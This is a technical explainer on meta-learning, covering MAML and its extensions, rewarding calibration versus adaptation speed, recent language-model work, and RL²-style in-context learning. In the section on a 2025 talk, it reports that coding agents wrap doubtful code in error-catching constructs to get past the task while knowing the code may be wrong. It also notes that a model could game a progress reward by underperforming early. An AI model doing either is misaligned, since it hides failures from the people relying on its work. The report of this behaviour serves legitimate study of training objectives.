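# Meta-learning as a training method, and whether it can reward calibration and adaptation speed instead of task score

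## What meta-learning trains and what it can reward

Meta-learning trains a model across many tasks so that it learns new tasks faster or better. Ordinary machine learning, by contrast, fits a model to one task and stops when the model does that task well. Many researchers call meta-learning "learning to learn". They have applied it to small image classifiers, game-playing programs and large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

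Researchers can choose what meta-learning rewards. They usually reward a model for how well it performs each new task, but they could also reward it for how quickly it learned the task, or for how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that does well by one of these measures can do badly by the others.

### From one task to many

Suppose a museum wants software that names moths from photographs. Its engineers collect a thousand labelled photographs of each of ten species and use them to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each batch of photographs, the software computes a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then uses gradient descent to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these steps, the network names the ten species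 reliably. If a curator then has a single photograph of an eleventh species, the network is of little use, because ordinary training needs far more than one photograph of a species.

The museum also has an archive of 500 other species, with twenty photographs of each. Meta-learning turns that archive into many small tasks. To make one task, the software picks five species at random, numbers them 1 to 5 and puts photographs of them into two sets. The model learns from the *support set*, which has one labelled photograph per species, five in all. The software then scores the model on the *query set*, which has fifteen different photographs per species, 75 in all.

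There are now two kinds of learning, one nested in the other. The *inner loop* is the learning within a single task, where the model uses the five support photographs to label the 75 query photographs. Early in training it might get 24% of them right, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. The *outer loop* is the training across tasks. It uses the loss on the query photographs to adjust the model's weights at the start of the inner loop, so that the same five support photographs would have led to better answers. The software then discards what the model learned about those five species and gives it a new task.

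After training on fifty thousand tasks, the model might need only one example of each of five moth species that were never in the archive to label 65% of query photographs correctly. The outer loop has taught it which features tend to separate one moth from another, such as wing pattern, and which to ignore, such as lighting.

The software renumbers the species in every task, so a model gains nothing by memorising that a certain moth is "number 3". It scores the model on the query set because a model could get full marks on the support set by storing five pictures.

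In symbols, the outer loop looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)} \left[ L\big(A_\theta(S_T),\, Q_T\big) \right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, and $p(T)$ is the *task distribution*, the set of tasks that training draws from, with their frequencies. $S_T$ and $Q_T$ are the task's support and query sets. $A_\theta(S_T)$ is the model that the inner loop produces from the support set, and $L$ is that model's loss on the query set. The whole expression is the average query loss over tasks. A designer can change $L$ to reward something other than accuracy, or change $p(T)$ to have the model learn other kinds of things.

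The inner loop can change the weights by a few steps of gradient descent, as in MAML, an influential algorithm from 2017. It can also leave the weights fixed and let the model work from examples in its input or memory, which is called *in-context learning*. When the tasks involve acting for reward, as in a game, the method is called *meta-reinforcement learning*.

Meta-learning research is almost forty years old. Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, that no small set of algorithms captures the essence of learning, and that a learner needs many strategies suited to different contexts. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn*, traces his later work from that thesis through self-modifying reinforcement learners and networks that learn to learn by gradient descent.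 Bengio and Bengio (1990), in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, added adjustable parameters to the formula that changes the strength of a connection between artificial neurons. They proposed finding good values with gradient descent or genetic algorithms, so that one learning process would design another. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1995), in *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs*, fitted such rules on one set of tasks and tested them on another, which is still the basic test of whether meta-learning has worked. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt gathered the early research in a 1998 book, *Learning to Learn*. Its working definition is that an algorithm learns to learn if its performance on each task improves with experience of that task and also with the number of tasks.

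### Three things to measure

*Task score* is how well a model performs a task, such as its accuracy or success rate, regardless of how confident it is or how quickly it learns. *Adaptation speed* is how much a model's performance on a new task improves per example, attempt or gradient step. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. For example, 70% of the claims a calibrated model makes with 70% confidence are true.

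In another invented example, two moth classifiers show how much calibration or adaptation speed can differ when task scores match. Both start on five unfamiliar species and end with the same accuracy on a hundred query photographs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 1 labelled photograph per species | 65% | 35% |
| Accuracy after 5 per species | 78% | 60% |
| Accuracy after 20 per species | 80% | 80% |
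| Confidence stated in the final 100 answers | 99% on all 100 | 90% on 60, 65% on 40 |
| Right answers at each confidence level | 80 of 100 | 54 of 60, 26 of 40 |

A reward for accuracy after twenty photographs scores the two models equally. But model A learns much faster, so a curator with only one photograph of each species would prefer it. Model B's confidence is more reliable. When it states 90% confidence, it is right nine times in ten, and the curator can use its 65% answers to decide which labels to check. Model A states 99% confidence in every answer, including the twenty it gets wrong.

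Other rewards would separate A and B. Accuracy averaged over the three stages is about 74% for A and 58% for B, so a reward based on that average would rank A higher. The Brier score would rank B higher. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better, and B scores 0.145 against A's 0.196. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief. Calibration alone is a weaker requirement. A third model that gets 80 of 100 answers right and states 80% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which labels to check. Its Brier score is 0.160, worse than B's.

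Standard meta-learning already rewards speed to some degree. Its outer loop rewards task score after a short inner loop, and the size of the support set determines how much speed counts. Model A wins easily with one photograph per species but only ties with the other model when there are twenty. Shrinking the support set does not reward calibration in the same way, because accuracy does not depend on stated confidence at any support set size. Researchers have found that scoring by accuracy alone encourages models to guess when they do not know the answer.

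### The case for rewarding learning itself

In a talk at TED AI San Francisco in October 2025, Rafael Rafailov, a reinforcement learning researcher at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, proposed changing what models are rewarded for. Reinforcement learning lets a model try things and rewards what works. According to VentureBeat's report of the talk, current practice gives a model one hard math problem, rewards it for a solution, and discards every abstraction or theorem it found along the way. Rafailov proposed giving the model a graduate textbook and having it work through the chapters and exercises in order, as a student would. Instead of counting solved problems, he said, "we need to reward their progress, their ability to learn".

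Rafailov's complaint was based on coding agents, programs that write and edit software on their own. An agent might implement a difficult feature one day and start from nothing the next, so "every day is their first day of the job". He also said that agents often wrap doubtful code in a construct that catches errors and lets the program keep running. In his account, the agents can tell that the code may be wrong, but they use this workaround because the training objective covers only finishing the current task. This complaint is as much about calibration as about learning, though Rafailov did not describe it that way.

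Rafailov thought the architecture of current models was largely adequate and blamed the data and the objectives. Changing the data may achieve much of what changing the objectives would. If a model keeps its memory as it works through a whole textbook, and the later exercises build on the earlier ones, then counting solved exercises already rewards learning, because a model that learned nothing from chapter one will fail in chapter five. Rafailov asked for environments in which learning and exploration "are necessary for success". Rewarding progress directly, such as the last score minus the first, is riskier because a model can raise that difference by doing badly at the start. As VentureBeat reported it, the talk offered analogies but no experiment. Rafailov said that meta-learning works at small scale, but conceded that bringing it to large models would need breakthroughs in memory, engineering,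 data and optimization.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that language models' failure to keep learning after training was a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Meta-learning is one possible remedy.

In *why don’t we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?*, Nottingham (2025) reports that meta-learning was hard to find at that year's NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. She found papers applying it to motion planning, mapping the visual cortex, predicting physical dynamics and writing system prompts, along with some theory. She was looking for work on long or economically productive tasks, or on using meta-learning to reduce the data that reinforcement learning needs, and found neither.

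Her main argument rests on that need. Nottingham cites Toby Ord's estimate that a yes-or-no reward at the end of a long attempt carries about one bit of information per 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Ordinary pre-training, in which a model predicts the next token of existing text, yields 3 to 16 bits per token. Because each reward carries so little information, a model that learns more from each one would be very valuable. She also reports the counterargument that the few bits from reinforcement learning are more useful because they bear directly on the task. She grants that meta-learning would help only with the kinds of tasks covered in training.

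Nottingham guessed that the missing research goes on inside AI companies, unpublished. Her evidence is thin. It consists of a gap in one conference's programme and an interview in which Sutskever declined to discuss how a machine might learn the way a teenager learns to drive. Part of the gap could be due to a change in vocabulary. She notes that researchers mostly stopped calling this kind of work "meta-learning" after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, turned out to learn from a few examples in its input.

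Since the talk, Rafailov's company, Thinking Machines Lab, has published two posts that describe rewarding a model for the probabilities it states. One is *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by the forecasting firm Mantic. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?", rewarding it for putting more probability on what happened. On a scale where answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general-purpose models.

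In July 2026 the company released a large model of its own. The announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling*, describes reinforcement learning against proper scoring rules on real-world questions with known outcomes, plus factual questions on which answering is worthwhile only when the model is likely to be right. The results support the point of the moth example. Without web search, Inkling scored 61.1 on the forecasting test ForecastBench, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, it scored 29.7%, compared with Gemini's 44.7%. The forecasting score comes from a different version of Inkling than the released one, and forecasting scores reflect knowledge as well as calibration. The announcement describes no reward for adaptation speed. It suggests that Inkling learns rapidly from further training but gives no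 figure.

Academic groups have gone further on learning across tasks. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) split the work between two models. An "actor" attempts tasks in text-based and game environments, and a "reflector" studies the attempts and writes instructions meant to help the actor on future tasks it has not seen. They trained the reflector with reinforcement learning and no human-written examples. The trained reflectors beat an untrained one on most of the held-out families of tasks, and some of the gains carried over to a substantially different environment. *LatentGym* (2026) is a testbed for learning across tasks that lets researchers control the hidden structure. Its bibliography lists several papers that apply meta-reinforcement learning, under that name, to language models. *Learning Long Context at Inference* uses an inner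 and an outer loop to train a language model itself. Through meta-learning, the 3-billion-parameter model learns to update its own weights as it reads a long text. At least some of what Nottingham found missing in 2025 is therefore now public. Interest has also continued. In *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, an invited talk at ICML 2026, Raileanu listed "meta-learning at scale" among three ingredients for automating science.

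The designer of such a system makes a series of choices, and the early ones limit the later ones. The designer first decides whether learning happens in the weights or in the context, and then which tasks to train on, since a model can only practise the kinds of learning those tasks demand. The next choice is whether to reward adaptation speed, calibrated confidence or both, which also means considering how a model might earn the reward without learning the intended skill. The designer then has to find out whether the skill carries over to *out-of-distribution* tasks, which differ from the training tasks in a specific way, and whether a model that learns quickly after its release is still safe to use.

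## Training a starting point with MAML and its extensions

When a model learns a new task by updating its weights, the outer loop has to improve something that the inner loop uses. The best-known choice is the starting point, the weights the model has before it sees a new task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary gradient descent produce a good model. The method is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that gradient descent can train, such as an image classifier or a controller for a simulated robot.

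### The algorithm

MAML begins with random weights $\theta$ and repeats four steps.

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task $i$, compute the loss $L_i^S$ on the support set and take a gradient step of size $\alpha$. This gives adapted weights $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^S(\theta)$.
3. Score the adapted weights on the query set, which gives the loss $L_i^Q(\theta_i')$.
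4. Change the starting weights to lower the summed query loss, using an outer step size $\beta$: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^Q(\theta_i')$.

Step 2 can also contain several gradient steps instead of one.

Step 4 is the unusual one. It measures the loss at the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ but changes the starting weights $\theta$, so the software has to work out how a change in the start would have changed the result of the inner step. The chain rule gives

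$$\nabla_\theta L_i^Q(\theta_i') = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i^S(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i^Q(\theta_i')$$

The last factor is the query gradient at the adapted weights, and the bracket converts it into a gradient for the starting weights. The identity matrix $I$ is in the bracket because shifting the starting weights shifts the adapted weights by the same amount. The shift also changes the gradient that the inner step follows, and the other term accounts for this change. That term contains the Hessian $\nabla^2 L_i^S$, the matrix of second derivatives, which has one entry for every pair of weights.

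For a network with 40,000 weights, roughly the size used in the early experiments, the Hessian has 1.6 billion entries. The software computes the product of the Hessian and the query gradient directly, which takes an extra backward pass through the network but avoids writing out the Hessian. With several inner steps, there is one bracketed factor per step, and the software must keep the details of every step in memory until the end.

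For classification tasks, MAML's loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the original method already rewards calibrated probabilities after adaptation as well as correct answers. Finn and colleagues reported only accuracy for these tasks, so their results don't show how well calibrated the probabilities were.

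### A worked example with one weight

A model with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show what MAML does differently. Suppose two tasks each have loss $\tfrac{1}{2}a(\theta - c)^2$, where $c$ is the best weight for the task and $a$ sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. The first task has $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, and the second has $a = 3$ and $c = 1$. The inner step size is 0.25, and the support and query losses are the same.

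The gradient is $a(\theta - c)$, so one inner step leaves a fraction $1 - \alpha a$ of the distance to $c$. This fraction is three quarters for the first task and one quarter for the second.

Joint training minimises the summed loss without any inner step. It gives a starting point of 0.75, the average of 0 and 1 with weights $a$ of 1 and 3. MAML minimises the loss after the step, $\tfrac{1}{2}a(1-\alpha a)^2(\theta - c)^2$, so it weights the tasks by $a(1-\alpha a)^2$. These weights are 0.5625 and 0.1875, which puts the starting point at 0.25. First-order MAML needs less compute because it omits the factor $1-\alpha a$ that the chain rule adds to the gradient. It therefore weights the tasks by $a(1-\alpha a)$, which is 0.75 for both, and the starting point is halfway between them at 0.5.

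| | Starting weight | Summed loss before learning | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.164 |
| First-order MAML | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.094 |
| MAML | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.070 |

Before learning, MAML's starting point has more than twice the loss of joint training's, but after learning it has less than half. Joint training starts close to the steep task's optimum because errors on that task add more to the loss. But a single step removes most of the error on the steep task and little of the error on the shallow one, so it is better to start near the shallow task's optimum.

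The poor start is a side effect, since MAML's objective doesn't reward it. If the outer loop rewarded the drop in loss instead, the example would have no best start, because the drop grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from both tasks.

The number of inner steps also matters, because a long inner loop leaves the outer loop very little to improve. After ten steps on the second task, only about a millionth of the original distance remains, wherever the model started.

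### What the 2017 experiments found

In the simplest experiment, each task was to reconstruct a sine wave from a few points, and the waves differed in amplitude and phase. Finn and colleagues used MAML to train a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, using ten points and one inner step per task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network jointly on all the waves and then fine-tuned it on each new wave, with an automatically tuned step size. Given five points from a new wave, the MAML network had a mean squared error of 0.67 after one step and 0.35 after ten. The jointly trained network had errors of 2.41 and 2.19.

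The MAML network kept improving after the single step it had trained for. It could also fill in the right half of a wave from points only in the left half, so it had learned something about the general shape of sine waves.

However, this test strongly favours MAML. Waves with different phases have different values at the same input, so a jointly trained network can only learn their average. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) used a version with phases spread over the full cycle, so the average wave is zero everywhere. They note that joint training cannot learn a very useful start "by design".

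The image experiments are closer to practical use. On Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, five-character tasks are easy, and MAML reached 98.7% accuracy with one example per character. MiniImagenet has small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object. Finn and colleagues trained on tasks built from 64 of these classes and tested on five classes at a time from 24 others. With one example per class, MAML reached 48.70% accuracy, compared with 43.56% for the best earlier method in their comparison and 28.86% for a fine-tuning baseline. With five examples per class, MAML reached 63.11%, compared with 60.60% for the best earlier method and 49.79% for the baseline.

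The reinforcement learning experiments used simulated robots, including a two-dimensional "cheetah" that had to run either forwards or backwards. Its controller was not told which direction earned reward, so it had to find out by trying. The average return was −50.69 before adaptation, 293.19 after one gradient step based on 20 attempts, and 315.65 after three steps. A rival method that adapted only some extra inputs, not the network's weights, was still at −44.08 after one step. Pretraining on all the tasks together sometimes gave a worse starting point than random weights.

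The cheetah's initial return is poor for the same reason as MAML's initial loss in the one-weight example. No single way of running suits both tasks, so the best start is one from which a small change in the weights produces a large change in behaviour.

### Cheaper ways to compute the outer gradient

First-order MAML computes the query gradient at the adapted weights and uses it in place of the gradient at the starting weights. Finn and colleagues found that this cut network computation time by roughly a third and barely changed accuracy on MiniImagenet, where the first-order version scored 48.07% with one example per class and 63.15% with five. They suggested that their networks are locally almost linear, which would make the second derivatives close to zero.

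On Omniglot tasks with twenty characters and one example of each, the first-order shortcut appears to lose more accuracy. Nichol and colleagues list 89.4% for first-order MAML and 95.8% for the full method. The true gap may be smaller, because Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018) got only 91.27% when they ran the full method themselves in *How to train your MAML*. They also cite another group that could not reproduce the original figure.

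Nichol and colleagues also explained why ignoring the second derivatives does so little damage. Take two batches of examples from the same task, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$, all measured at the starting weights. If the inner loop takes one step on the first batch, then to a good approximation for small $\alpha$ the outer gradients are

$$\text{MAML: } g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1 - \alpha H_1 g_2 \qquad \text{First-order MAML: } g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$$

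On average, the two Hessian terms are equal, and each is half the gradient of the inner product $g_1 \cdot g_2$, which is large when the two batches' gradients point in the same direction. Because the terms have minus signs, training increases this inner product. This moves the starting weights to a point where a step that helps with one batch also helps with others from the same task.

First-order MAML keeps one of the two terms without computing second derivatives. It computes the query gradient after the inner step has moved the weights, so the gradient already reflects the curvature along that step. In the one-weight example, joint training weights a task by $a$, first-order MAML by $a(1 - \alpha a)$, and full MAML by $a(1 - \alpha a)^2$.

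The same paper introduced Reptile, which is simpler still. It draws a task, trains on it for several steps, and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained weights, with no need for a separate query set. With a single inner step, Reptile is identical to joint training, so it needs at least two to differ from it. In the one-weight example, Reptile's starting weight is 0.75 with one inner step and 0.68 with two, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of steps grows.

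On MiniImagenet, Reptile scored 49.97% with one example and 65.99% with five, slightly better than MAML. In those tests, both methods classified all the query photographs together and used statistics from the whole group, which a curator with only one moth to identify couldn't do. Without those statistics, Reptile scored 47.07% and 62.74%. Nichol and colleagues also tried Reptile in reinforcement learning but got negative results, because joint training was hard to beat there.

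Implicit MAML removes the memory problem without giving up the second derivatives. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, replaced the short inner loop with a problem that has a definite solution. The adapted weights $\phi^*$ are those that minimise

$$L^S(\phi) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \phi - \theta \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises moving far from the start, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero, so $\nabla L^S(\phi^*) + \lambda(\phi^* - \theta) = 0$. Differentiating that equation with respect to $\theta$ gives

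$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = \Big(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla^2 L^S(\phi^*)\Big)^{-1}$$

This matrix replaces the bracketed term in MAML, but it depends only on where the inner loop ends, so the software doesn't have to store the steps that led there. It doesn't have to invert the matrix either, since about five rounds of an iterative solver give a good approximation to the product it needs.

Implicit MAML improves on ordinary MAML far more in memory use than in accuracy. In a test on Omniglot, ordinary MAML filled the memory of a 12-gigabyte graphics processor after about 16 inner steps, while implicit MAML's memory use stayed constant however many steps it took. With a more powerful inner optimiser, implicit MAML scored 96.18% on the hard Omniglot tasks. Its best result on MiniImagenet was 49.30%, against 48.70% for MAML, with margins of error near two points.

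### Stability and step size

MAML can be hard to train. Antoniou and colleagues showed three runs that differed only in their random seed, and two of them became erratic. They attributed this to the long path of the outer gradient, which passes backwards through the same network once for each inner step and can vanish or explode along the way.

Their improved version, MAML++, combines six changes. One of them is relevant to rewarding adaptation speed. Instead of scoring only the final adapted weights, MAML++ scores the query set after every inner step and adds up the losses:

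$$\sum_{j=0}^{N} v_j\, L^Q(\theta_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ are the weights after $j$ steps and $v_j$ is the importance of that step. A model that learns in one step does better on this sum than a model that needs five, even if both reach the same final loss. Antoniou and colleagues introduced the sum to make training more stable, though, and they gradually shifted the importance towards the last step during training. When they kept the early steps at full importance, the final loss could be higher than in ordinary MAML. This is weak evidence that rewarding speed can reduce final performance.

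Another change is to use first-order gradients for the first 50 of 150 rounds of training and second-order gradients after that. The early rounds run faster, and Antoniou and colleagues saw no exploding or vanishing gradients with this schedule. MAML++ scored 52.15% on MiniImagenet with one example and 68.32% with five, compared with 48.25% and 64.39% for their own run of MAML. With one example and only one inner step, MAML++ still reached 51.05%.

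In tests of each change alone on the hard Omniglot tasks, learned step sizes raised accuracy the most, from 91.27% to 95.77%. Scoring every step steadied training but raised accuracy only to 91.53%.

The main idea of an earlier method, *Meta-SGD* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), was to learn a separate step size for each weight. The outer loop trains these step sizes together with the starting weights. A step size can be negative, so the outer loop also controls the direction of each change. In the one-weight example, Meta-SGD could start at 0 with a step size of one third. On the first task, the weight stays at 0, which already solves the task and has zero gradient. On the second task, one step moves the weight to exactly 1, which solves that task, so the summed loss after learning is zero.

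The measured gains are smaller. On sine waves that also varied in frequency, error after one gradient step on five points was 0.90 with Meta-SGD, compared with 1.13 with MAML. On MiniImagenet with one example per class, Meta-SGD scored 50.47% after one step, compared with 44.40% for MAML limited to one step. Meta-SGD doubles the number of values to train, so MAML++ instead learns one step size for each layer and inner step.

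All of these versions still use one start for every task. Baik, Hong and Lee (2019), in *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning*, measured how much tasks conflict over where that start should be. Each task in a batch gives a direction in which to move the starting weights, and MAML moves them along the sum of these directions. The researchers calculated the angle between each task's direction and the sum, and found the most conflict in the deeper layers of the network, which tend to hold more specialised features. They added a small network that uses a task's gradients to scale down each layer's starting weights before the inner loop begins. This can remove parts of the shared start that would hinder learning the task.

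### Learning a distribution over weights

A few examples often leave a task ambiguous. If five photographs of one moth species all show brown moths on bark, they don't establish whether the colour or the background matters. MAML produces one set of adapted weights, which represents only one interpretation of the examples. A Bayesian learner would keep several interpretations, weighted by probability, and would be less confident when their predictions disagreed.

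*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) showed that MAML already works partly like inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model. In such a model, each task has its own weights, drawn from a shared prior, a distribution that describes which weights are likely before any data arrive. MAML's starting point acts as the centre of this prior, and taking only a few inner steps keeps the adapted weights close to that centre, as a prior would.

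For linear regression with squared error, a fixed number of gradient steps gives exactly the same weights as Bayesian estimation with a bell-shaped prior centred on $\theta$, whose width depends on the step size and the number of steps. In the one-weight example, one step moves the weight to $(1 - \alpha a)\theta + \alpha a c$, a weighted average of the starting point and the task's best value, just as a Bayesian estimate averages prior and data. The correspondence is looser for deep networks because the inner loop may not reach the most probable weights.

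Ordinary MAML uses a single point from each task's distribution over weights. Grant and colleagues added an estimate of the distribution's width, based on the curvature of the loss around the adapted weights. Their method, LLAMA, scored 49.40% on MiniImagenet against MAML's 48.70%, a difference well inside the margin of error. LLAMA took nine hours to train, compared with five for MAML.

The evidence on uncertainty is visual. Several sine curves drawn from the adapted distribution spread out more when the ten given points came from an uninformative part of the wave. That is the right behaviour, but it doesn't show calibration, which would require comparing the width of the spread with how often the true curve falls inside it.

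*Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) addresses ambiguous tasks. Its algorithm, PLATIPUS, learns a distribution over starting weights and runs gradient descent from samples of that distribution, which produces different models for the same task. In one test, five face photographs given as positive examples shared three attributes, so it was unclear which attributes defined the class. PLATIPUS could sample classifiers that used different attributes to define it.

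The paper also used the uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, and this improved learning from few examples, so the uncertainty is informative. It could still be badly calibrated, because choosing the next example only requires ranking examples by certainty. A model whose probabilities were all too high could rank the examples correctly.

*Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) adapts a whole set of weights at once and also changes the reward. In its reinforcement learning version, the "chaser" is the weights after a few steps on a first batch of attempts at a task. The "leader" continues from there with more steps on new attempts. The outer loop treats the leader as fixed and moves the starting weights so that the chaser lands closer to it. This rewards starting weights that get in a few steps to where longer training would have taken them, which is close to rewarding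 adaptation speed directly. The method relies on the longer training being good, since a chaser that matches a poor leader still gets full reward.

### Does MAML learn fast or reuse what it has?

MAML might work because its starting weights are set up to change a great deal in a few steps, or because they already contain features that suit almost any task in the distribution and so need to change very little. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested which explanation is right.

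Raghu and colleagues divided the network into its final layer, the head, and everything before it, the body. The head has to change in every task because the software renumbers the classes each time. They trained networks with ordinary MAML and then froze the body during adaptation to new tasks. On MiniImagenet, freezing the body lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five, so adapting the body helps a little when there are more examples to learn from.

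They also measured how similar each layer's output was before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Layers in the body scored above 0.9 and the head scored below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

If the body hardly changes, there is little point in adapting it, so Raghu and colleagues proposed ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), whose inner loop adapts only the head in both training and testing. ANIL scored 46.7% and 61.5% on MiniImagenet, and it trained 1.7 times as fast as MAML and ran 4.1 times as fast in use. It also did well in reinforcement learning. On the cheetah's forwards-or-backwards task, its return was 363, compared with 170 for their run of MAML.

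They then removed the head at test time and classified each query photograph by comparing its features with those of the support photographs. Nothing in the network changed during the task, and accuracy was as good as before. This let them compare the features that different kinds of training produce.

| How the body was trained | Accuracy, 1 example per class | Accuracy, 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
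| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| ANIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary classification of all training classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| No training (random weights) | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| All tasks at once, with one shared head | 26.5% | 34.2% |

On these benchmarks, MAML's outer loop mostly produces good features, which are clearly better than those from ordinary classification. The fast learning mostly consists of attaching labels to those features. An unadapted model scores about 20% on a five-way task because the classes are numbered at random, and a few steps later it scores 48%. The model may have made that steep improvement by learning only which number goes with which kind of object.

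Adaptation speed is hard to reward because a high score after one step earns the same reward whether the model learned something new in that step or already knew nearly everything it needed. The score can distinguish these cases only when a new task requires features that the training tasks did not.

Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with standard benchmarks, where test classes resemble training classes. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes a later method by Oh and colleagues, BOIL, which reverses ANIL by freezing the head and adapting the body. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different domain than the training images. *Meta-ticket* concludes that relying on feature reuse may be a poor strategy for such tasks. The reuse that Raghu and colleagues found could therefore result from the similarity of the benchmark tasks rather than from a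 limit on what an inner loop can learn.

### MAML in the age of large language models

MAML is still used when the network to be adapted is small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Adaptive Constraint Propagation*, applied it to software that forces a language model's output to follow strict rules, such as a valid data format. The software checks many constraints as the text grows, and the order of these checks affects how much work it wastes. Their system, MetaJuLS, trains a small network to choose the order. The tasks used for MAML training are different human languages, output formats and types of constraint.

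The trained network adapts to a new language or task in 5 to 10 gradient steps, which take 5 to 15 seconds. Shihab and colleagues report that it runs 1.5 to 2 times as fast as well-optimised alternatives and stays within 0.2% of the accuracy of the best parsers (programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences). The large language model itself does not change.

Researchers rarely apply full MAML to a large language model's weights, partly because of the memory it requires. The Omniglot network that filled the memory of a 12-gigabyte processor after 16 steps had only four layers. A language model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Five inner steps on all of its weights would create another 80 gigabytes of adapted copies, and the outer gradient would also need intermediate results. Software can recompute some of this instead of storing it,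 but that takes more time. *Investigating Meta-Learning Algorithms for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2019) already cited the computation and memory needed for second derivatives as a drawback of MAML when language models were far smaller.

Computing time is a further obstacle. Li and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that meta-learning requires training many learners, one for each task the outer loop visits, and that computing time rises steeply if the learners are large or need more than a few examples. A first-order method avoids the second derivatives but still has to run every inner loop.

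Training through an inner loop does not always take a prohibitive amount of compute. *Learning Long Context at Inference* shows that it can work for a self-updating language model of moderate size. ANIL suggests another way to reduce the compute, by letting the inner loop change only a small part of the network.

There is also less to gain from meta-learning a starting point than there was in 2017. The analysis by Nichol and colleagues applies to ordinary training too. When gradient descent takes many small steps on batches from the same source, it favours weights where progress on one batch helps with the next. They suggested that this partly explains why fine-tuning works so well, and predicted that joint training followed by fine-tuning would remain a strong rival to meta-learning. Pretraining a language model on a wide range of text is joint training on a very large scale, and it produces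 models that can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, with no inner gradient steps to differentiate through.

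## Training a network to learn from its context

In-context learning leaves the weights fixed during a task, so the network has to keep a record of its experience and act on it. The outer loop trains the weights so that the network uses this record well.

### RL² and the learned learner

Two papers from November 2016, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues), applied versions of this idea to tasks that involve acting for reward. Both trained recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next as memory. RL² trains its network as follows.

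1. Draw a task from the task distribution, such as a maze with a target somewhere in it, and clear the hidden state.
2. At each step, give the network its current observation, its last action, the reward that action earned and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. The network updates its hidden state and chooses an action.
3. When an attempt ends, start another in the same maze and keep the hidden state.
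4. After a fixed number of attempts, move to a new task. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights towards more total reward across all the attempts at a task.

The hidden state carries over from one attempt to the next, so the network can use what it found in the first attempt during the second. Clearing the state between tasks stops the network from applying one maze's layout to another. The reward in step 4 covers every attempt, so later attempts can make up for reward lost by exploring in the first. Nobody programs a rule for exploring, so the outer loop has to find one.

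Duan and colleagues gave their agent two attempts at each maze. In the best training run, successful attempts in small mazes took an average of 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second. In mazes larger than any in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. But the agent sometimes found the target on its first attempt and then searched for it again from scratch on the second.

### What the network has to keep track of

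A two-armed bandit is a simpler task, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out 1 or 0 with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, each new task had two payout probabilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network had 100 pulls to earn as much as it could.

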